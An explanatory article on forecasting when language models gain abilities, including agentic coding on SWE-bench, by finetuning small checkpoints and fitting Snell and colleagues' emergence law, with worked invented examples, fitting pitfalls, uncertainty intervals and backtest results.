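# Forecasting when language models acquire agentic abilities from small finetuned models

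## The forecasting problem and why a flat line of zeros cannot be extrapolated

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers pretrain the network on an enormous body of general text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The result is called a base model. Researchers summarize its quality by its pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, where a lower loss is better. The loss is measured in nats per token, a nat being the unit of information based on natural logarithms. It falls along a regular curve as parameters and training compute increase. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that this trend has held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

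Particular abilities are much less regular than loss. Some are missing from every small model and appear in a larger one, and the loss curve doesn't show when this will happen. Forecasting it before anyone has trained the larger model is hard for ordinary test questions and harder for agentic tasks, in which a model has to work through many steps with tools.

There are two ways to get a base model to perform a task. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few worked examples into the model's input and lets it continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. In finetuning, a developer updates the parameters by training the model further on examples of the task. Here, finetuning is used to forecast the abilities of prompted models.

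### A software repair, from issue to tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In an agentic benchmark, the model takes many actions in an environment, receives the result of each, and is scored on the final outcome. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, a program that offers it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output.

The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the code as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average), and must produce a patch, which is a file of edits. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these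 tests fails on the old code and passes after the developers' own fix, and the others check that nothing else has broken. The task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, with no partial credit.

One task concerned pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint can warn about leftover notes in code, such as comments that begin with TODO, and users can choose which tags it looks for. According to the issue, pylint ignored tags made only of punctuation. When the tags "YES" and "???" were selected, it flagged "YES" but not "???". *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints an agent's whole trajectory on this task, including its thoughts, its actions and the output it received.

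The agent took thirteen actions. It wrote a small test file and ran pylint on it, which reproduced the fault. It then searched the code for the option's name, including its leading dashes, and got an error because the search tool treated the dashes as one of its own options. The agent repeated the search and got the same error. When it dropped the dashes, it found 24 matches, nine of them in one file, where it found the pattern that recognises tags. The pattern required a word boundary after the tag, and there is none between a question mark and a colon. The agent changed the condition to accept any non-word character or the end of the text, ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the patch. The patch passed the tests, but it differs slightly from the developers' own fix, and Yang and colleagues caution that it may have side effects the tests do not catch.

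Such scores depend a good deal on the scaffold. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the SWE-bench tasks when it received the issue with some retrieved files and had to write a patch in one go, but 12.5% when it worked as an agent through Yang and colleagues' scaffold. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes harder successors with longer tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro, that have appeared since. Still, a forecast about a model on an agentic benchmark is a forecast about that model in a particular scaffold.

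### Emergence and the flat line

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models get larger, performance stays near the floor score, which is what a system gets by guessing or doing nothing, and then climbs well above it. The floor is 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test and zero on SWE-bench, where an empty patch doesn't fix the failing test. The onset is the point where a prompted model first scores above the floor, and a pre-onset model is one that still scores at the floor when prompted.

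The following table uses invented scores for four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before it.

| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2% | 9% | 24% | 42% |

Before Model 4 exists, Tasks A and B have identical scores, so no curve fitted to those scores could distinguish them. A model that fails all 500 tasks of a benchmark probably has a true success rate below about 0.6%, but the zeros don't show whether or how fast that rate is rising, which a forecast needs.

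Task C has one. In its simplest form, a relation that OpenAI has used for such forecasts is

$$-\log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants that one fits to the data. For Task C the left-hand side goes from 3.9 to 2.4 to 1.4, shrinking by about two fifths at each step. One more step brings it to roughly 0.86, which is a pass rate of 42%. Try the same with Task A and the first thing to compute is the logarithm of zero.

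OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real case. Before GPT-4 had finished training, its developers predicted its pass rate on groups of short Python problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good, with the largest error on the easiest group. But the developers left out the fifteen hardest problems, and they fitted the relation only where every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of tries, because very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate". Even when scores are rising, forecasts don't always hold over such a large gap in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports tests on one benchmark in which models trained with less compute were used to predict the score of an existing model trained with more. The forecasts were useful only when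 the gap was within about two orders of magnitude.

People have misread flat lines before. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later model of broadly the same type, rose above chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations of training compute, roughly eight times GPT-3's total, so more scale was enough.

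The scale at which an ability appears in one family of models also doesn't reliably predict where it will appear in another. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores first rose from near zero at 2 × 10²² training operations, and those of Google's LaMDA at 10²³. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version scored above chance on fourteen tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Better data or design can evidently substitute for some scale, which is a reason to measure scale by pretraining loss instead of model size.

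### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts. If the errors are independent, the score is about $p^L$, which can stay near zero and then rise sharply even as $p$ improves steadily. For twenty tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from one in a million to 1%, which can still look like zero on a small test. Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the score to 36%.

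Their evidence fits this account. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became gradual improvements. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one for multiple choice and one for exact matches.

Agentic benchmarks look like the extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, with the steps of a trajectory in place of tokens. The analogy is loose, because an agent can recover from an error, as the one working on pylint did after two failed searches. Still, very different failures get the same zero. On another SWE-bench task, Yang and colleagues' agent reproduced the fault, found the relevant class and then scrolled through a long file until its budget ran out. It was plainly closer to success than the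 off-the-shelf CodeLlama models, which Jimenez and colleagues found typically produced placeholder text or unrelated code.

Critics of the mirage argument have two replies. The first is that some jumps remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored two broad multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the right answer, a continuous measure, and still found that the trend changed at a certain pretraining loss. The second is that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade sums. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) make this point in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* with the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724, which is only one wrong token but an error of 7,000.

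The survey by Berti and colleagues, revised to include work from 2026, leaves open whether abilities appear suddenly as models scale. It reports that Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. Near the threshold, the runs split into a failing group and a succeeding group, even under a continuous measure, while the chance of success rose smoothly with scale. If that holds for large models, onset depends partly on luck in the individual run, and a forecast should give a range. In contrast, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition among several thousand public models on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because pooling models with different onsets could make a sharp threshold in each family look like a gentle slope.

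The other reply matters more for forecasting. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, observe that in many practical settings the discontinuous measure is the one people care about. A maintainer has little use for a patch that doesn't work, even if most of its tokens are right. A smooth measure is also hard to define for agents. Scoring patches by their similarity to the developers' own would have penalized the pylint repair, which passed. Even where a smooth measure exists, forecasters still have to determine the value at which the pass rate will start to rise. Wei and colleagues had already found tasks on which the loss improved while the score stayed flat, and they concluded that the improvement did not let them predict when the score would rise. So the forecasting problem remains even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about its cause.

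### The idea of a finetuning forecast, and its users

Snell and colleagues get around the flat line by finetuning models on the task. A model that scores at the floor when prompted may score above it after finetuning, so finetuning moves the onset of the ability towards weaker models, which already exist. The fewer the finetuning examples, the stronger a model must be to show the ability. One can therefore finetune the available models on smaller and smaller sets of examples, track the onset as it moves back towards stronger models, and use a fitted formula, the emergence law, to extend the trend to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of how strong a model must be to show the ability without finetuning, and such a model may not have been trained yet.

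The usefulness of such a forecast depends on its lead, which is the ratio of the training compute the first post-onset model needs to that of the strongest model used to make the forecast. Snell and colleagues intend these forecasts for developers, policymakers and investors, but do not say how much warning each would need. Converting a lead into time requires an assumption about how fast training compute grows. If the compute of the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a twofold lead would give six months' warning and a fourfold lead would give a year. Better training data or methods would shorten both times.

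Developers probably need the least from a forecast. One use Snell and colleagues describe is choosing between two pretraining datasets by predicting which will bring the onset sooner. For this, predicting the order matters more than predicting the date, and the trial runs have to use little compute. At a fourfold lead, trying both datasets takes about half as much compute as training one model to the onset.

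People who build evaluations need enough time to have a test ready. Jimenez and colleagues screened about 90,000 proposed code changes to get 2,294 tasks, and a test of a dangerous ability may take longer to build because its developers cannot collect the tasks from public code. Forecasting an ability also requires a benchmark and training examples for it, so evaluators can use the forecast to predict when an existing test will become informative, but not to anticipate an ability for which they have no test.

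Governments will probably need the longest warning. Snell and colleagues say policymakers would want time to assess and prepare for abilities such as deception, help with biological weapons and malicious software agents. If it took three years to prepare a rule and the staff to enforce it, the same fourfold annual growth would require a 64-fold lead.

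## Fitting the emergence law, step by step

Snell and colleagues forecast the pretraining loss at which an ability emerges from a grid of scores, with a row for each small model and a column for each amount of finetuning data. They fit a single formula to the whole grid, extrapolate it to a prompt-sized amount of data, and put an interval around the forecast. The extrapolation can span a wider range than the data, so even a formula that fits the grid well may not forecast accurately.

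### Collecting the scores

The small models can all be checkpoints from one pretraining run, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Each has its own pretraining loss, $L$. For most of their tests, Snell and colleagues used six to nine checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. The earliest checkpoints had been trained on 10 billion tokens and the last on a trillion. Using one run is reasonable because checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about the same at equal pretraining loss, whether prompted or finetuned. Loss can therefore stand in for both model size and length of training, as long as every loss is measured on the same text. To compare two OpenLLaMA series with different pretraining data, Snell and colleagues had to measure both on held-out pages from C4, a common web corpus.

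The data amount, $D$, is the number of examples in a finetuning set. Snell and colleagues started with the full training set, then used a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and added sizes near the smallest at which the 3B checkpoints could still score above the floor. These smallest useful sets, often a few hundred examples, are the closest to the prompted case and the most informative about it. At each size below the full set, they drew two independent random samples, since a single small sample may be unusually helpful. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used thirteen training sets for each of eight checkpoints, or 104 finetuning runs, in addition to a small search for good training settings.

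The onset seems to move only if training changes the model's parameters. Snell and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Changing the number of examples in the prompt did not noticeably move the onset, and neither did training a short prefix while the model stayed fixed. Low-rank finetuning, which restricts the update to a small number of trainable values, moved it about as far as full finetuning, even at the lowest possible rank. Using it could greatly reduce the computing resources the runs need, though the comparison covers only one benchmark. Snell and colleagues also say they don't understand why finetuning shifts the onset.

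### The two formulas

For the score of a model with loss $L$ after finetuning on $D$ examples, Snell and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{Perf} = A\cdot\max(E(D)-L,\;0)+B$$

Here $E(D)$ is the onset, in nats, for models with that much finetuning. If a model's loss is above $E(D)$, the model is too weak to score above the floor, $B$, because the difference is negative and the maximum is therefore zero. Once the loss falls below $E(D)$, the score rises linearly by $A$ for each further nat the loss drops. This flat-then-sloping shape is called a ReLU, and its elbow is at the onset.

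Real scores don't turn as sharply as a ReLU, and earlier work had found that an exponential curve describes them well. Snell and colleagues chose the ReLU because they wanted a definite point of onset and cared less about the scores beyond it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which studies a mechanism that forms inside models during training, instead defines onset as the first bend in a line made of three straight segments. It mentions the steepest slope and the first crossing of a threshold as alternatives. The onset points from these definitions can differ enough to matter. For example, if scores rise from zero by 50 percentage points per nat after the elbow, a 5% threshold places onset a tenth of a nat later than the elbow does. That gap equals the largest error that Snell and colleagues still count as a success.

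The onset in turn depends on the amount of data:

$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

This is the emergence law. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so $C$ is the onset for a model with a single example. The term $k(\log D)^{\alpha}$ is how far, in nats, $D$ examples move the onset towards weaker models. Each doubling of the data moves the onset by the same distance when $\alpha$ is 1, and further than the previous doubling when $\alpha$ is larger. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because changing it only rescales $k$.

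Snell and colleagues chose this formula because it worked in practice, and they don't derive it from any theory of finetuning. That is normal in the field. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, lists intuition, earlier results and existing code among the reasons researchers pick one form over another.

There is also an optional term for gains that have nothing to do with the ability. A finetuned model can learn which answers are common, for example, and on GSM8K a system that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues add a constant $\Delta$ to the predicted score of every finetuned model and leave it out for prompted ones:

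$$\mathrm{Perf} = A\cdot\max(E(D)-L,\;0)+B+\Delta\cdot\mathbb{1}_{\text{finetuned}}$$

The last symbol equals 1 for a finetuned model and 0 otherwise. This term lets them include the small models' prompted scores in the fit, with $D$ set to the low-data limit $D_0$, the number of examples in the prompt. These scores are all near the floor, but each is evidence that the prompted onset lies at a lower loss than that model's. In their tests, the extra term improved the forecasts only slightly.

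### An invented example

Suppose that $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.80$ nats, with natural logarithms, and that scores rise by $A = 50$ percentage points per nat from a floor of $B = 0$. Leave out $\Delta$. For 500 examples the logarithm is 6.21, its square is 38.6, and a hundredth of that is 0.39, so the onset is at about 2.19 nats. The same sum gives 2.38 nats for 2,000 examples and 2.61 for 8,000. With five examples in a prompt it gives 1.83. Four checkpoints, with losses of 2.5, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0 nats, would then get these scores:

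| Checkpoint loss (nats) | Prompted, $D_0 = 5$ | $D = 500$ | $D = 2{,}000$ | $D = 8{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.4% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 0% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 2.1 | 0% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 25.4% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 9.3% | 18.9% | 30.4% |
| *Onset* | *1.83* | *2.19* | *2.38* | *2.61* |

The prompted scores are all zero, but the onset can still be recovered from the finetuned scores in the other columns. Between the last two checkpoints, the finetuned scores rise by 5 points as the loss falls by 0.1 nats, so $A$ is 50 points per nat. At $D = 500$ the best checkpoint scores 9.3%, which puts it 0.19 nats past the onset, so the onset is at 2.19 nats. The same calculation gives 2.38 and 2.61 for the other two columns. These three onsets are just enough to determine $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$, and the resulting law gives an onset of 1.83 nats at $D = 5$. A prompted model would need a loss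 0.17 nats lower than the best checkpoint's before it began to score.

The choice of $D_0$ is a little arbitrary, since nobody knows whether five examples in a prompt are equivalent to five finetuning examples. In this example, setting it to 1 or 10 instead of 5 moves the forecast only to 1.80 or 1.85 nats, but setting it to 50 moves it to 1.95. Snell and colleagues found that their forecasts barely changed as long as $D_0$ stayed below about ten times the number of examples in the prompt.

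### Fitting all the parameters at once

Real scores are noisy, and a column may have only one or two scores above the floor, too few to locate its elbow from that column alone. Snell and colleagues therefore put the emergence law inside the score formula and fit $A$, $B$, $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ together, along with $\Delta$ if they use it. All the columns then share one slope and one floor, so even a column with few scores above the floor can contribute an onset. This assumes that the amount of finetuning doesn't change how steeply scores rise.

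The fit minimizes the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, each weighted in inverse proportion to $D$. In the invented example, a score at 500 examples counts sixteen times as much as one at 8,000. The weights are meant to make the formula fit best at small $D$, the end from which it will be extended. But small training sets also tend to give the noisiest scores, which is why there are two samples at each size.

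The fitting error has many local minima, where any small change to the parameters makes the fit worse even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Snell and colleagues therefore start with a broad search, computing the error for every combination on a coarse grid: 41 values of $A$, 11 of $B$, 21 of $k$, 19 of $\alpha$ and 21 of $C$, or about 3.8 million combinations. They keep the best 100,000 and run L-BFGS from each. L-BFGS is a standard optimizer that reduces the error using its slope and an estimate of its curvature. They then choose the parameters from the run that ends with the lowest error.

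Such a search usually works but is not guaranteed to find the minimum. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) tested the same kind of search for ordinary loss scaling laws on four published sets of training runs. With about 3,000 starting points, the search's final fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and on one dataset a grid of only 32 starting points did better. Snell and colleagues use far more starting points, so badly missing the minimum is probably a smaller risk for them than having several very different parameter sets that fit almost equally well.

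### When the data cannot choose the formula

Suppose we fit a straight line in $\log D$ to the three finetuned onsets from the invented example, which means fixing $\alpha$ at 1. The best line has a slope of 0.152 and misses the three onsets by 0.006, 0.013 and 0.006 nats. The fit would look excellent on a graph, but at $D = 5$ the line gives an onset of about 1.48 nats, and the correct answer is 1.83.

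Better measurements wouldn't easily have exposed the error. At 50 points per nat, a miss of 0.013 nats changes a score by about 0.6 percentage points. If the benchmark has 500 tasks and the model solves about 14% of them, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Other formulas do just as well on the data:

| Formula for the onset | Largest miss on the three onsets | Onset at $D = 5$ |
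|---|---|---|
| Straight line in $\log D$ | 0.013 nats | 1.48 nats |
| Power of $D$ itself, $1.23 + 0.42\,D^{0.132}$ | none | 1.75 nats |
| Square of $\log D$, which generated the data | none | 1.83 nats |
| Cube of $\log D$ | 0.012 nats | 1.99 nats |

The power of $D$ passes exactly through all three onsets but still gives a different forecast, because the forecast extrapolates far below 500 examples. The natural logarithm of the number of examples falls by 2.8 from 8,000 to 500, and by another 4.6 from 500 to 5. There are no finetuned scores above the floor between 500 and 5 examples, so the forecast depends on the choice of formula.

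The prompted scores, all zero, can show that a forecast is too early but not that it is too late. Fitting the fourth power of $\log D$ puts the onset at 2.08 nats, so the best checkpoint, at 2.0, should already score about 4% when prompted. It scores zero, which counts against that formula. The zeros don't count against an onset of 1.48 nats, because they are consistent with any onset below 2.0.

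Ordinary scaling laws have the same weakness. Mlodozeniec and Frei found two power laws that fit an artificial dataset with errors within 1% of the best possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the two laws differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On the four published datasets, fits at least as good as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146. They conclude that a forecaster should report the whole range of near-best fits. For an emergence law, a quick approximation is to fix $\alpha$ at several values, refit the other parameters each time, and see how much the forecast changes while the fit stays good.

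Some evidence supports Snell and colleagues' choice of a power of $\log D$. They compared it with a power of $D$ on four benchmarks where the true onset was already known from stronger models, and the logarithmic version generally came closer. But they report the method's accuracy on the same four benchmarks, so part of that accuracy may come from choosing the formula that suits them, which a forecaster can't do on a new benchmark where the true onset is unknown.

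### Why one checkpoint is not enough

It is tempting to save money by finetuning one good small model on many amounts of data. The scores usually follow a smooth curve and the fit can be nearly perfect. It still can't give the onset. For a model that is past the onset, substituting the emergence law into the score formula and multiplying out gives

$$\mathrm{Perf} = Ak\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + \big[A(C-L)+B\big]$$

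With only one model, $L$ never changes, so everything in the square brackets merges into a single constant. The curve determines only $\alpha$, the product $Ak$ and that constant, but calculating the forecast, $k(\log D_0)^{\alpha}+C$, requires separate values for $k$ and $C$.

The best checkpoint of the invented example shows how much this leaves open. Its scores of 9.3%, 18.9% and 30.4% lie exactly on the curve $0.5(\log D)^2 - 10$. So do the predictions from each of these sets of parameters, all with $\alpha = 2$ and $B = 0$:

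| $A$ (points per nat) | $k$ | $C$ (nats) | Forecast onset (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.90 | 1.91 |

The curve reaches zero at about 88 finetuning examples, so this checkpoint needs roughly that many to score above the floor. Extending the curve below zero gives −8.7 points at $D = 5$, which can be treated as a notional shortfall. But converting this shortfall to a distance in nats requires dividing by $A$, which can be estimated only from models with different losses. More training sets or a longer test would make the curve more precise but would not change the table above.

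For this reason, a high $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for, is weak evidence that a forecast is sound. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, which applies an emergence law to SWE-bench, reports an $R^2$ of 0.95 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.99 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. These values show that scores grow smoothly with the amount of data, but not where the onset is. The two models also can't simply serve as two points on one slope, because their pretraining losses come from different text.

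Without noise, two models past the onset at the same $D$ would give $A$, and a third still at the floor would give $B$. Snell and colleagues also give three checkpoints as the minimum for fitting a ReLU, but a fit to so few can be unreliable. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they split the last six checkpoints into two alternating sets of three and fitted the law to each. One fit missed the true onset by 0.04 nats and the other by 1.66.

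### Attaching an interval

Snell and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a forecast in two ways. Their main method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws parameter sets at random, with sets that fit the scores well drawn more often. Each draw gives an onset, and the middle 90% of these onsets form the interval. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all parameter values as equally likely before the data are considered, and take 100,000 draws with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

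A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours good fits. The sampler draws a parameter set with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{error}/\text{temperature}}$, so a low temperature keeps the draws close to the best fit and a high one lets them spread. In a textbook analysis, the noise in the scores determines the temperature. Snell and colleagues found the sampler extremely unstable without tuning, so they tried seven temperatures from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-9}$ and kept the highest at which the draws still centred on the best fit. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the width of the interval depend partly on tuning. When the draws are well behaved, a tenfold increase in temperature makes the interval about three times wider.

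The other method, the bootstrap, imitates repeating the experiment. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, refits the law, and does this many times. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a plain version for loss curves, with 200 new datasets and a 95% interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. Snell and colleagues use 1,000 datasets and draw each score in proportion to its weight, so that small training sets keep their influence. On MMLU, their two methods gave nearly the same 90% interval, 1.83 to 1.87 nats from MCMC and 1.82 to 1.87 from the bootstrap. On GSM8K, the MCMC interval was 1.81 to 2.00, while the bootstrap interval was 1.98 to 2.04, less than a third as wide.

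A bootstrap can also go wrong without any visible sign. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 work on the Chinchilla model set the standard for fitting loss curves, reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one of their exponents. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped too early. In the bootstrap, it hardly moved from its starting point, so every repetition gave almost the same answer.

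Even a correct interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Both methods let $\alpha$ vary, which covers some of the uncertainty about the curve's shape, but neither allows for a formula outside the family. They also can't account for random variation between pretraining runs when all the checkpoints come from a single run. Finetuning runs from the same checkpoint share its peculiarities, so 104 runs from eight checkpoints provide less evidence than 104 independent runs would.

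### From nats to parameters and compute

Nobody budgets a training run in nats. To say how large a model must be, a forecaster needs a loss scaling law for the same family of models, usually of the form

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{T^{q}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. The forecaster fits the five constants to finished training runs, sets $L$ equal to the forecast onset, chooses a rule for how $T$ grows with $N$, and solves for $N$. Training compute is then about $6NT$ floating-point operations.

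If all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, the token term is constant and merges into the irreducible loss. Snell and colleagues used this shorter version for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens each. They read the four losses off a published graph as 1.75, 1.675, 1.575 and 1.5 nats. Four points don't determine three constants tightly. Curves with irreducible losses of 0 and 1 nat both pass within 0.01 nats of every point, but the first reaches 1.40 nats at about 196 billion parameters and the second at about 249 billion.

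Omitting the irreducible loss causes a larger error the further the curve is extrapolated. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on Pythia, a public series of models, by fitting curves to the models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A curve without an irreducible loss predicted a loss half a nat too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. A forecaster who used that curve would expect the onset much too soon. Including the term doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because its value is hard to estimate from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent fits, each based on 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and finds that they agree well near the data but give very different estimates of the irreducible loss.

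Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla training runs from a published graph and refitted the same formula, which gave an irreducible loss of 1.82 nats instead of the original 1.69. If the invented checkpoints belonged to that family, with 20 training tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 2.0 nats would take about 26 billion parameters under the original fit and about 45 billion under the new one. Reaching the forecast onset, 1.826 nats before rounding, would take about 410 billion parameters under the original fit and more than 200 trillion under the new one, because the forecast is now less than 0.01 nats above the irreducible loss. The straight-line forecast of 1.48 nats is below both irreducible losses, so no model of that family would reach it under either fit.

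A simpler law uses compute alone:

$$L = L_\infty + c\,X^{-r}$$

Here $X$ is training compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, fitted such a law to one of their model series and found an exponent $r$ of 0.091. At that rate, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 2,000 times as much compute, so a small error in nats becomes a large one in compute. They also show that a checkpoint from the middle of a run lies on a different curve from a finished model. The exponent is the same, but the other two constants change, partly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Intermediate checkpoints can therefore be used to fit the emergence law, but converting loss to compute requires the curve for finished runs.

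The loss curve flattens as models grow, so an interval that is symmetric in nats extends further toward larger models when converted to parameters. In the LLaMA 2 forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark, the lower end of the interval was 1.324 nats with MCMC and 1.285 nats with the bootstrap. That difference of about 0.04 nats raised the upper limit from 509 billion parameters to 830 billion.

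## How accurate the method was on question answering, mathematics and code

The main test of the emergence law is still the one Snell and colleagues ran in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, still cites its result. The test was a backtest, meaning that Snell and colleagues made forecasts using only weak models and checked them against stronger models that already existed. They fitted the law to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA 3B, then looked for the true onset using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same series, which had passed it by the end of their training.

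They did this on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether an English sentence is grammatical. None is agentic. The most a model has to do is write a few lines of working before answering a GSM8K question.

### Predicted and true onsets

The "true" onset is itself an estimate, which Snell and colleagues made by fitting the flat-then-sloping curve to the prompted scores of all three model sizes. The table gives the results in nats, with the 90% MCMC interval and the lead as a ratio of compute.

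| Benchmark | Predicted onset | True onset | 90% interval | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 |

The best estimates are close, with a largest error of 0.064 nats, but the intervals are less reliable. On MMLU and CoLA, the true onset lies outside both the 90% interval and the bootstrap interval. If the 90% intervals were accurate, two or more misses in four benchmarks would happen only about 5% of the time. Four benchmarks are too few to prove much, but the intervals are probably too narrow. On GSM8K, even the best-fit forecast falls just outside its own interval.

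The two misses go in opposite directions. The ability took a stronger model than forecast to appear on MMLU, but it appeared on CoLA in models weaker than any the forecast interval allowed for. The CoLA error is worse for someone who wants advance warning.

Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it is within 0.1 nats, a margin that is less strict than it sounds because loss changes slowly with scale. Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters differ by 0.075 nats, and going from the 13B to the 34B model lowers the loss by 0.1 nats but takes 2.6 times the compute. The comparison is rough because LLaMA 2 and the models in the study were trained on different text. Still, a forecast could be off by a whole model size and count as successful. The margin corresponds to about as much compute as the leads on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

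The choice of benchmarks also narrowed the test. Snell and colleagues needed tasks that the 3B checkpoints failed and the larger models could do, so the onset had to fall in the gap between them. Three of the four true onsets are within 0.02 nats of each other. Guessing 1.83 nats every time would have matched the emergence law on CommonsenseQA, beaten it on MMLU and CoLA, and failed only on GSM8K. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than four accurate predictions of widely spread onsets would be. It is still some evidence, because nobody could have known to guess 1.83 and a bad fit can miss by far more than 0.1 nats, as the refits below show.

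The GSM8K forecast has a different problem, which is that three of the 3B checkpoints it used had already passed the true onset. Snell and colleagues reply that those checkpoints score below 3%, that nobody without access to larger models would have noticed they were past the onset, and that the method still works without them. The last point is only partly right. Leaving out the last three checkpoints, presumably the three in question, gives an error of 0.110 nats, just over the margin, and the error falls to 0.044 only when the last four are left out.

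The law did predict one ranking correctly. The second OpenLLaMA series differs from the first mainly in its pretraining data, and Snell and colleagues used the 3B checkpoints of both to predict which would reach the onset on MMLU sooner. With loss measured on C4, the predicted onsets were 2.254 nats for the first series and 2.311 for the second, and the true onsets were 2.226 and 2.318. The second series was ahead as predicted, but by 0.092 nats rather than 0.057. The two intervals did not overlap, so the correct ranking was not just luck, but the test covers only one pair of datasets.

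### How much warning a fourfold lead gives

To measure the leads, Snell and colleagues removed the latest 3B checkpoints one at a time and refitted the law each time. They then took the weakest set of checkpoints that still gave a successful forecast and compared the compute used to train the strongest checkpoint in that set with the compute used to train the first post-onset model.

This procedure needs hindsight, because a forecaster who doesn't yet know the true onset can't tell which of several forecasts is successful. On GSM8K, the forecast succeeded with two checkpoints removed, failed with three and succeeded again with four. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the lead of 3.9 comes from the success with four removed, where the strongest remaining checkpoint had seen 210 billion tokens. With only two removed, the strongest remaining checkpoint had seen 629 billion tokens, three times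 as many, and the lead shrinks to 1.3.

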